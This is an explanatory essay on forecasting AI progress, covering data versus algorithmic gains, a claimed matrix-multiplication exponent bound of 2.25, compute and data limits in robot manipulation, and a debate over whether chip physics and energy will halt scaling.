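Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include every gain that added compute does not explain. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of this remainder comes from better data. Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2, which is about two years older, even though the two models have almost the same design. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, chosen to resemble what the benchmarks test. Developers also pay heavily for expert-written examples, and Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply them, each had revenue of around a billion dollars.

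Millidge offered this as an impression from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy tests, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a gain of 12.0, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7.

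Multiplying these figures gives 44. But when Patel and Han changed both together, the gain was a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. So the improvements overlap, much as the transformer's components did.

The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 may not hold for the largest models. Small models benefit from careful filtering of their training text because they have little room for useless material. Large models can absorb lower-quality text, and they need so much text that strict filtering would force them to train repeatedly on what is left. Many design improvements are also meant to keep very large training runs from failing, and that benefit would not show up in an experiment at 10^19 FLOP.

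Millidge's argument applies mainly to estimates based on benchmarks. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict fixed texts such as Wikipedia articles, and training on exam questions should help much less with that. But they acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

### Which figure to use in a forecast

Most of these estimates cover only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's estimate also includes gains from later stages, such as reinforcement learning.

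| Estimate | Result held fixed | What counts as progress | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | score on ten easy tests | pre-training recipes and data, at small scale | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | loss on web text | mainly design, extrapolated along with growing budgets | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | loss on fixed texts | all of pre-training except added compute | about 3 |
| Scher | level on a benchmark index | everything, including imitation of stronger models | 16 to 60 |

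In the 2026 Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gave a new best guess of around 10-fold a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He finds this figure hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10-fold yearly gain implies that methods became about a million times more efficient between them, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho expects that better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of the increase, but he is not convinced that they account for all of it.

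A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have assumed that pre-training efficiency would improve threefold a year while budgets kept growing at their usual pace, since the estimate comes from a period of such growth. The estimate was not good evidence that the rate would hold with a fixed budget, which matters for forecasts about automated AI research. Threefold was also too slow for predicting how soon a smaller developer can match today's best model, and something like 10- to 20-fold a year fits the recent record better.

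### Matrix multiplication cannot get below n^2.25

Faster matrix multiplication is one source of efficiency that also has a limit in principle. Nearly all the arithmetic in training a neural network is multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, and the ordinary method uses n multiplications for each, or n³ in total. The usual FLOP counts assume this method. A faster one could therefore reduce the computation needed for training without changing the model.

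In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The method also works when each entry is itself a block of numbers, so it can be used again to multiply the blocks. A matrix with n = 2^k rows then takes 7^k multiplications, which is about n^2.81. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that later researchers lowered the exponent to just above 2.37. Many hoped to reach 2, according to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021). No method could get below 2, because writing down the answer already takes n² steps.

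In October 2026, OpenAI published a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Later that month, *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the method for other researchers. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that on 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can have a smaller exponent, along with a machine-checked version of part of the proof.

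For n = 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, the exponents compare as follows:

| Exponent | Operations | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^12 | ordinary method |
| 2.81 | 1.7 × 10^11 | Strassen, 1969 |
| 2.37 | 3 × 10^9 | best before October 2026 |
| 2.25 | 10^9 | best possible |
| 2 | 10^8 | impossible |

The lower bound rules out any method whose number of operations grows more slowly than these exponents allow. For example, because 2.24 is below 2.25, no method can multiply every pair of n-by-n matrices in at most K·n^2.24 operations for all n, however large the constant K. The bound covers exact products of arbitrary matrices. It does not apply to matrices with many zeros or other helpful structure, or to methods that give approximate answers, and AI developers already use both kinds of shortcut.

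Whether a fast method is useful in practice depends on the constant K. A method that takes K·n^2.25 operations needs fewer than the ordinary one only if n^0.75 is larger than K. If K is 1,000, n must exceed 10,000, which is roughly the size of the matrices in large language models. If K is a million, n must exceed 100 million, and a single matrix of that size would fill 20 petabytes at two bytes per number. The record-setting methods before 2026 had constants far too large to save operations on any matrix that people actually multiply.

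The lower bound does not fix the constant factor either, so it leaves room for large savings at any particular size. It also does not cap the compute-equivalent gain, because the gains in the studies above came from models that reached the same result with less matrix multiplication, and the bound does not limit how much of it a model can avoid.

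## Robot manipulation, where data may be scarcer than compute

Cheaper compute helps most when developers have plenty of data to process, which most robot developers lack. Manipulation, meaning grasping, moving and working on physical objects, is one of the abilities where machines most visibly trail people. The companies working on it also use far less compute than language model developers.

### Moravec's paradox

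In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult's level, but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. He explained this gap, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Natural selection has shaped perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. Arithmetic feels harder than picking up a cup because people have little machinery for arithmetic, while ancient parts of the brain control grasping unconsciously.

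The explanation accounts well for the failure of hand-written programs, because nobody can write down rules for a skill they perform unconsciously. It is less helpful for machines that learn from examples. Networks could recognise photographs well by 2012, about a decade before they could hold a good conversation, even though vision is many times older than language. If the age of a skill determined its difficulty, machines should have mastered language long before vision. The web was full of photographs and text from which machines could learn both skills, but there is no comparable record of the finger movements and forces people use to open jars.

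No known principle rules out dexterous machines, and human hands show that a physical system can be dexterous. When a person can steer a robot through a task by remote control, the robot's body is good enough for that task, at least at the operator's speed, and only the software is missing. Compute and data are therefore probably the main limits on tasks an operator can do this way, and hardware is probably the main limit on the rest.

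### From a vision-language model to a moving arm

Most leading systems are now robot foundation models, which learn from broad data before developers adapt them to particular tasks. A common type is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers build one in roughly four steps:

1. They take a vision-language model, which has already learned from pictures and text to recognise objects and follow instructions. It is usually small. Physical Intelligence's π0 uses one with 3 billion parameters and Figure's Helix one with 7 billion.
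2. They give it a way to output movements. For an arm with a gripper, one action can be seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper.
3. They train it on demonstrations, which pair what the robot's cameras and joint sensors recorded with what the robot did next.
4. They fine-tune it on extra demonstrations of the task they care about.

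The simplest training rule for the third step makes the average of

‖a − f(o, c)‖²

as small as possible, where o is the sensor data, c the instruction, a the demonstrator's action and f(o, c) the model's. This goes wrong if half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, because the average of the two paths runs through the cup. Many models therefore learn a distribution of likely actions and sample from it. Imitation has another weakness. A small mistake can put the arm somewhere no demonstrator ever took it, where the model has nothing to imitate, much as language models make more errors after reading their own.

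Developers have four main sources of data, and each lacks something:

| Source | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control of robots (teleoperation) | real images with matching robot actions | speed, since every hour of data takes an hour of somebody's time |
| Video of people | a huge variety of tasks and objects | robot actions and contact forces |
| Simulation | images, actions and forces in any quantity | accurate friction and contact |
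| World models, which generate video of what would happen next | new situations without new recordings | reliable physics |

Developers can collect data on one robot and use it for others. Google DeepMind (2025) trained its first Gemini Robotics model mainly on demonstrations from a two-armed platform called ALOHA 2, then adapted it to other arms and to Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo.

The largest robot manipulation datasets are still small compared with those used to train language models. Generalist AI, a robotics company, trained its GEN-0 model on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation, according to the investment firm Activant Capital. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 135 years to record that much. At ten actions a second, the dataset would contain about 10 billion actions, whereas large language models learn from tens of trillions of tokens. The comparison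 is crude because every action comes with images, but the difference is roughly a thousandfold, so even a large error would leave the robot dataset much smaller.

### One per cent of the frontier's compute

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 manipulation models that had worked on real robots, and found in August 2025 that the largest typically used about 1 per cent as much as frontier models in other fields. Some of its estimates:

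| Robot model | Training compute (FLOP) | Frontier model of the time | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, July 2023 | 5.7 × 10^23 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.7% |
| π0.5, April 2025 | 6.1 × 10^22 | GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 0.03% |
| GR00T-N1.5, June 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 0.12% |

The 1 per cent comes from comparing two fitted trend lines, and it probably understates the gap. PaLM-SayCan, a 2022 system, raises the robot trend line because it contained a very large language model that Google had trained for other purposes. Epoch AI also counts all the earlier training of any component that affects the robot's actions. The most compute it found for robot-specific training was about 10^23 FLOP, for GR00T-N1.5, roughly one two-thousandth of the frontier trend. However, it could not estimate the compute behind several models, including Gemini Robotics.

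The two lines rise at nearly the same rate, about 4.5-fold a year for robots and 5-fold for the frontier. At those rates, a hundredfold gap is a lag of about three years.

Epoch AI concluded that compute "doesn't seem to be the blocker". Google and Nvidia have far more compute than they use on their manipulation models, so their low use isn't due to a shortage, as it might be at a company with little compute. According to Epoch AI, they can't use more of it effectively, possibly because of scarce data and hardware limits.

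The Chinchilla formula shows how this could happen. With a fixed set of demonstrations, developers can use extra compute to train a larger model, which reduces the loss from limited model size but not the loss from limited data. The two readings of the evidence are therefore compatible. Compute isn't what holds robots back today, and developers don't spend more on it because, with the existing data, the gain wouldn't justify the expense.

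Capable robots may still need a lot of compute. If data became plentiful, the best use of it would be to train much larger models, a situation Epoch AI calls a "compute overhang". Simulation and world models also turn compute into data. Nvidia's Cosmos world models supplied training data for GR00T-N1, and the largest of them took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 20 times as much as GR00T-N1. Epoch AI's totals exclude this compute. Another reason to keep a robot model small is that it must respond quickly, often on a chip that the robot carries.

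### How much data better robots need

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, looked for scaling laws in 327 papers. Thompson also led the study of what lower error rates cost in image recognition. Only 13 per cent of the papers varied the amount of data, the model's size or the compute. For each experiment with at least three data points, Sartor and Thompson fitted

error rate = (A/D)^α + E

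where D is the number of demonstrations, and they used the same form for model size and compute. Halving the part of the error above the floor E then takes 2^(1/α) times as much of the resource.

| What grows | Median exponent | Increase needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.217 | 24 times |
| Parameters | 0.172 | 56 times |
| Compute | 0.105 | 740 times |

The last row bears directly on Epoch AI's inference. It comes from a single paper, which varied how many times the model passed over its training data. Extra passes add compute without adding data, and they helped very little. The runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, so the result may not hold for large models, but it is what one would expect if data were the constraint.

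Sartor and Thompson concluded that robot performance improves faster with scale than language model performance does, but their comparison is doubtful. They compared their exponents, which describe the failure rate above a floor, with Kaplan's, which describe a language model's total loss with no floor. The refitted Chinchilla formula does have a floor, and its exponent for data is 0.366, higher than the robots' 0.217. Loss and failure rate are also different quantities, so neither comparison is strong evidence about which improves faster.

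Robots needed much more additional data to improve on new tasks than on tasks like those in training. The mean exponent was 0.389 for familiar tasks and 0.155 for new ones, so halving the error took about 6 times the data on familiar tasks and nearly 90 times on new ones. These averages come from 15 experiments on familiar tasks and 27 on new ones. When Sartor and Thompson kept only the experiments that fitted the formula well, the figure for new tasks fell to about 25 times. The variety of the data seems to matter more than the quantity. Sartor and Thompson cite a study by Lin and colleagues in which the exponents for adding new objects and environments ranged from 0.446 to 0.844, so two to five times as many were enough to halve the error.

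The best success rate in each experiment averaged 67 per cent, but many jobs need at least 99 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent means cutting errors 33-fold, which would take about 300,000 times as many demonstrations at the mean data exponent of 0.276. The largest public dataset had 2.5 million demonstrations, so on this evidence a forecaster at the end of 2024 would have expected reliable robots to be a long way off.

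Newer industrial results arrived much faster than that. Generalist AI released GEN-0 in November 2025 and reported that performance improved predictably with data and compute once its models passed 7 billion parameters. Activant Capital reports that average success on a set of dexterous tasks rose from 64 per cent with GEN-0 to 99 per cent with its successor, GEN-1, released in April 2026. By the formula above, this would have taken about 400,000 times the data, which nobody could collect in five months. Better methods, or more training on those particular tasks, must explain most of the gain.

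GEN-1 also folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help. If each attempt is independent, a robot with a true success rate below about 96.6 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of a run that long. This suggests that GEN-1 folds T-shirts reliably, though a company chooses which runs to publish, and the run doesn't show how well the robot would fold shirts with buttons.

### Brooks on the missing sense of touch

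Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that developers are collecting the right data. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticised companies that planned to teach humanoids by showing them video of people at work.

Brooks's argument starts from the human hand, which has about 17,000 touch receptors, around a thousand of them in each fingertip. In an experiment he describes, a person whose fingertips had been numbed took about four times as long to pick up and light a match, although she could still see. Video doesn't record what those receptors detect. Brooks adds that learning from raw data worked for speech, images and text only because engineers had spent decades working out how to capture and encode them, and there is no such tradition for touch. He concluded that the humanoids of the day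 would not become dexterous this way, however much money investors put in.

Brooks's claim is about one source of data, and he did not present it as a limit in principle. Robots with no sense of touch soon did better than many roboticists expected. Benjie Holson had devised household challenges for humanoids, such as opening a lock with a key and spreading peanut butter, partly because he thought they would require force sensing. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only vision. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson admits he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do, and says adding more demonstrations seems to be enough.

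These results refute the idea that a robot must feel a key to turn it, but not Brooks's main point. The demonstrations came from people operating the robots, so they contained the robot's own actions, which video of people does not. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, report that the robots succeeded in only about 52 per cent of attempts at these challenges on average. The robot was about five times slower than a person at using the key, and nobody showed it opening an unfamiliar lock.

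Touch sensors address Brooks's objection most directly. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm that handles both books and bags of sweets, has sensors that measure how hard it is pressing. These sensors let developers collect the missing touch data, but developers have to start from nothing, and data from one sensor may not suit another. Simulators can supply contact forces without real-world collection, but they still get friction wrong often enough that developers add real data for delicate work. World models are a weaker answer, because a model trained only on video has no touch data either.

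A forecaster in 2025 should have accepted Brooks's account of the limits of video but given less weight to his prediction about dexterity, since developers could use other data. The evidence since then fits that view. Figure has used only human video to train a robot to navigate, but the robot's underlying motion control came from teleoperation and simulation.

### What robots could do in 2026

Rivière and Denain rated robots on individual tasks in February 2026:

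| Task | Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | over 99% reliable, according to roboticists | production |
| Folding basic laundry | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | validated in the lab |
| Inserting small objects precisely | 83% when threading laces through eyelets | significant limits |
| Cleaning a kitchen | separate parts of the job only | significant limits |
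| Assembling IKEA furniture | a robot positions planks while a person drives the screws | early research |

Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain consider this a minor obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. They see transfer to new objects, surroundings and tasks as the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one place, and they advise readers not to assume transfer unless somebody has shown it.

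Warehouse robots can do without much transfer because owners can arrange the building around them. DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, with 99 per cent of them acceptable, but towels are all much alike. Homes differ from each other and change every day, though there are some signs of progress there too. Physical Intelligence trained one model on data from about 104 homes and showed it tidying bedrooms in others, and a later model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. But average performance across many chores remains poor, with robots failing about 88 per cent of household tasks according to Stanford's AI Index, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*.

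A robot's success rate can differ greatly between similar tasks. A humanoid controlled by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Screwing a bulb in requires lining up the thread, which is already engaged when the robot starts unscrewing.

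Google DeepMind released the next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apollo 2 humanoids picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, with a 96 per cent success rate. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that the company has not disclosed the number of attempts, how long they took or whether the robots kept pace with the line.

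This is a real factory task, and a few years ago no humanoid could have done it. Rivière and Denain found that this kind of task, with known parts in a fixed place, is the easiest for robots. If the 96 per cent applies to each bracket and errors are independent, about two in three containers of ten brackets would have no errors. A factory would need a person or a second system to catch the mistakes, as Amazon does when Vulcan requests help.

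### Whether general models will overtake robot models

All these forecasts assume that robots will improve through more robot data. *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (Michael, August 2026) argues that they might not need it. Robot models currently gain little from each new general-purpose model, because a small vision-language model can already identify the objects on a table. But a sufficiently capable general model might control robots itself, perhaps by instructing a simpler motion policy. It might also build much more realistic simulators, work out the missing actions in existing video, or invent better training methods. Robotics could then improve faster than its own scaling laws predict.

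Michael concedes that physical skill may require more real-world data than any model can infer. One possible sign of this is that coding agents had helped in many nearby fields but had not yet dramatically sped up robotics.

A month earlier, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had tested the first of these routes in *Claude plays robotics*, giving language models control of several robots, mostly in simulation. When the models moved a robotic arm directly in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, they succeeded between 0 and 5.5 per cent of the time. Part of the difficulty was locating things in space. On a subset of the tasks, the success rate of the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, rose from 6 to 32 per cent when it could place a cursor on the camera image to read off the object and its distance.

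Speed is a separate problem. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while each model generated its next command. Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models generated 0.2 to 0.4, so they were 200 to 400 times too slow. This is a limit of inference compute, and it is much less severe for an arm bolted to a table, because the arm won't fall over between commands.

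The models did far better when a VLA proposed each movement and they could accept, change or replace it. On familiar tasks, though, they all did worse than the VLA alone because they overrode its correct proposals.

*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology site, argues that such weaknesses are starting to disappear in newer models like Fable and Astra. It points out that a general model able to control robots could operate any robot with an internet connection, whereas most robot software today has to be customised for each type of machine. Artificial Analysis has built a benchmark for this ability, in which language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. None of the models in Anthropic's tests could get the G1 to stand up from the floor. Scores on the two tests are not directly comparable, because Berman and colleagues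 found that the means of control matters as much as the model. A simulator also removes some of the friction and wear that make real objects difficult to handle. Even so, Michael's argument would gain support if general models came to complete most of the ten tasks.

If the argument is right, a new general model will improve a robot's performance on unfamiliar tasks without any new robot data. Berman and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks that their vision-language-action model (VLA) never completed by itself. Most language models added little when they supervised the VLA, but Mythos Preview solved a significant share of the tasks with the same VLA and the same training. Three tasks are too few to overturn the scaling evidence, but the result is a reason for forecasters to allow for much faster progress than the supply of demonstrations alone would suggest.

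## Chips, energy and the claim that physics will end progress

Language model developers have bought all the compute they could get, but Tim Dettmers thinks physical limits will soon make adding more not worthwhile. Dettmers, who works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let large models run in less memory by storing their numbers in fewer bits. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he estimated that scaling had one or perhaps two years left. Within a week, Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the company Together AI, replied with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*.

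### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers reasons roughly as follows:

1. Computation is physical. A chip has to bring information from far away to the place where it does arithmetic. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic cheaper but help much less with the moving.
2. The transformer is already close to the most efficient way of combining local arithmetic with distant information.
3. Graphics chips reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as faster memory and numbers of 16, then 8, then 4 bits.
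4. Linear progress needs exponential resources, so each equal step costs a multiple of the one before.
5. Exponentially better chips used to cancel that rising cost. Without them the bill itself grows exponentially, and more scaling soon becomes physically infeasible.

He expected better connections between chips, within racks and data centres, to help until 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers's title is stronger than his forecast. He counts physical work as part of AGI, so his conclusion depends partly on robots. He also expects AI to spread through the economy, and in January 2026 he wrote that people who cannot use AI agents will struggle to find good jobs. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he and Fu agreed that agents are useful. His prediction that chips and capability will plateau is the part a forecaster can check.

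Step 4 is consistent with the scaling laws for language models, but step 5 is historically wrong. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, and on a log scale, better chips account for a quarter of that growth and higher spending for the rest. Spending was growing exponentially long before 2025. If chips stopped improving and spending kept growing at the same rate, a tenfold increase in training compute would take 22 months instead of 17.

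### Moving a number costs more than multiplying it

Dettmers is right about step 1. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, list typical energy costs for CMOS, the standard technology for silicon chips. For a 16-bit number they work out as follows, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

| Action | Energy |
|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation | 0.15 pJ |
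| Moving the number across the chip | 10 pJ |
| Reading the number from a memory chip | 80 pJ |

A chip that fetched a new number for every operation would use over 500 times as much energy on fetching as on arithmetic. Matrix multiplication avoids this by reusing numbers. Two n-by-n matrices hold 2n² numbers, and the ordinary method performs about 2n³ operations on them, so each number takes part in about n operations.

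Dettmers overstates when he says that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to its length. Only the delay of a plain wire grows with the square of its length, because its resistance and capacitance both grow with length.

Reuse is hard when a model writes text for one person, because the chips have to read all its active parameters from memory for each token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives the example of a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, which can read 64 terabytes a second. The model GLM-5 has to read about 21 gigabytes per token, or about 40 billion parameters at four bits each, so reading from memory limits the server to at most 3,047 tokens a second. The chips' peak arithmetic would be enough for roughly 900,000, so more than 99 per cent of it is idle. When the server handles hundreds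 of people at once, the chips can read a parameter once and use it for everybody. This is why Dettmers says that efficient deployment of a large model needs many users.

### What better use of the chips could add

According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu's main reply was that developers waste most of the capacity of the chips they already have. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, reached only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak arithmetic speed, and models in use often reach less than 10 per cent. Fu thinks that designing software and hardware together could recover much of the unused capacity.

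Low utilisation supports both men's arguments. As Dettmers says, chips sit idle partly because data cannot arrive fast enough, and better software can reduce that idle time only by moving less data. But some idle time has other causes. In the single-user example, real servers fall far short of 3,047 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis attributes this to the delay in starting and synchronising many small programs, which engineers can shorten without faster memory.

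The headroom Fu describes is also small compared with the growth he is defending. Going from 20 per cent to 100 would multiply useful compute by five, which equals one year of the recent growth in training compute, and no large run gets near 100 per cent.

Training with 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones could add about another factor of two. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that converting the finished DeepSeek-R1 model to the company's 4-bit format lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent. In a training comparison, a rival 4-bit format needed 36 per cent more tokens to reach the same loss, which would cancel much of the doubling. Dettmers had already listed 4-bit arithmetic as the last of the one-off features. Neither describes savings that could continue for decades.

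Fu also argued that the models available in late 2025 were weak evidence of what existing hardware could do. They had been trained on older chips, and clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips had hardly contributed yet.

### Chips, systems and models a year later

Dettmers's claim about chip prices was already wrong when he made it. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak performance by its price. It multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers, so a chip gains nothing just by doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. This removes most of the benefit of the shorter formats that Dettmers called one-off. In the table, an H100 at its 2025 price counts as 1:

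| Nvidia chip | Introduced | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.65 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.00 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 1.76 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2.33 |

From the A100 to the GB300, performance per dollar rose 3.6-fold, or about 29 per cent a year. Averaged across all spending on AI chips, it has grown faster since 2023, at 49 per cent a year, partly because Google and Amazon get their own chips at cost. Until mid-2024 that average had grown only 6 per cent a year, so the case for scepticism was stronger then. Buyers have since moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the GB200 and GB300, which made up about four fifths of spending in the last quarter of 2025.

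Measures of peak arithmetic don't address the complaint about memory, though. Epoch AI has since built an index that includes memory and communication between chips. Its *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents per unit of 8-bit computing therefore grew about 1.8-fold. Dettmers had allowed for gains of this kind until 2026 or 2027, so they don't contradict his forecast yet.

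Model capabilities have not plateaued, though Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau. In the eleven months after his essay, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 54 to 95.8 per cent, OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and Epoch AI's index of model capabilities kept rising at its earlier pace. Better training methods contributed to all these gains, so they don't isolate the effect of scaling, but they still bear on Dettmers's conclusion, which was about AI progress as a whole.

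Dettmers's estimate of one or two more years of scaling runs until December 2027, so a slowdown could still arrive by then. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in chip sales is slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. A forecaster reading the essay in 2025 should have accepted that memory and communication would increasingly limit chips, but asked for a calculation behind the estimate, since Dettmers did not give one.

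### How far silicon is from the physical limits

Physics does set a minimum energy for ordinary computing. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and after a chip resets it to 0 there is only one. The disorder that the bit loses has to go somewhere, and it leaves as heat. Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961:

E = k_B T ln 2

Here T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the result is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. One joule could therefore erase 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

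An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 10^15 16-bit operations a second at its peak, so each operation takes 7 × 10^−13 joules, or 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. That ratio exaggerates the room for improvement, because a single FLOP erases many bits. An AND gate, for example, turns two bits into one, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. To multiply two 4-bit numbers, a chip combines every digit of one with every digit of the other in 16 such gates, then adds the results in 12 more small circuits. It overwrites all the intermediate bits when the next multiplication begins.

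Ho and colleagues count about 300 transistors in a lean 4-bit multiplier, of which perhaps 30 switch in each operation. A 16-bit multiplier has 16 times as many pairs of digits to multiply, so it needs roughly 4,800 transistors. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, because the chip also needs control circuits, memory and support for other number formats.

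Each switch also needs more than Landauer's minimum. At that energy, random thermal motion would constantly flip bits by accident. A dependable switch takes somewhere between 3 × 10^−20 and 10^−18 joules, or 10 to 350 times the minimum. Then there are the wires. Their energy per operation is

E = C × L × N × V²

where C is the capacitance per metre, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged and V the voltage. Capacitance per metre has hardly changed in 15 years. Lowering the voltage saves the most, because it enters as a square, but below about 0.1 volts a transistor's "on" and "off" become too hard to tell apart in a complex circuit.

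Ho and colleagues gave each of these quantities a range and drew many random combinations. The middle of the distribution is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, which they convert to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold gain from the H100 would take about 21 years, until the early 2040s. Even the 40-fold gain would take until about 2037. Ho and colleagues support the idea that conventional chips have a ceiling, but they put it well beyond 2027.

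Their estimate may be too generous about the energy needed to move data, which is the issue Dettmers cares about. They assume that the short wires inside an arithmetic unit are representative, which leaves out most of the energy used to move data to and from external memory. A model that constantly fetches new data would have a lower ceiling.

The ceiling also covers only one class of machines, since Ho and colleagues exclude optical connections, analogue chips, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible computing. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it erases nothing and Landauer's minimum does not apply to the step. For example, one such gate leaves its first bit alone and flips the second whenever the first is 1, so applying it twice restores both bits. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) point out in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*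 that a machine that keeps writing results to blank memory needs a supply of blank memory, and wiping used memory takes exactly the energy the machine appeared to save. A machine can clear its intermediate results by running those steps backwards, but nobody has built a reversible chip that competes with ordinary ones.

Energy is currently a small part of the cost of computing. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and five years of electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour adds about $3,000. Even if the chips were free, computing would be only 11 times cheaper unless it also used less energy. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, about the largest today, takes $20 million of electricity at the H100's peak efficiency and would take $100,000 at the estimated silicon limit.

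### What a brain does with 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so no law of physics requires a power station for human-level thought. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* describes sceptics who expect human-level AI to need an extraordinary amount of hardware, and considers what would follow if each robot needed 10,000 high-end chips to control it. At 700 watts a chip, each robot would need 7 megawatts, or 350,000 times the power of a brain, and robots that expensive to run would replace very few people.

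Comparing a brain with a chip requires an estimate of how much the brain computes. The best-known estimate comes from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He multiplied the number of signals that cross the brain's synapses each second, between 10^13 and 10^15, by 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. He thought that 10^15 FLOP a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that more than 10^21 was unlikely to be needed.

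| Assumed FLOP per second | FLOP per joule at 20 watts | Compared with an H100 | Compared with the silicon limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 0.35 times | 0.002 times |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 35 times | 0.17 times |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 3,500 times | 17 times |

The last column uses the limit for 16-bit operations. If 4-bit numbers are precise enough, even the bottom row is only slightly beyond the limit. So whether silicon can ever match the brain's efficiency depends on where the true value falls in Carlsmith's range.

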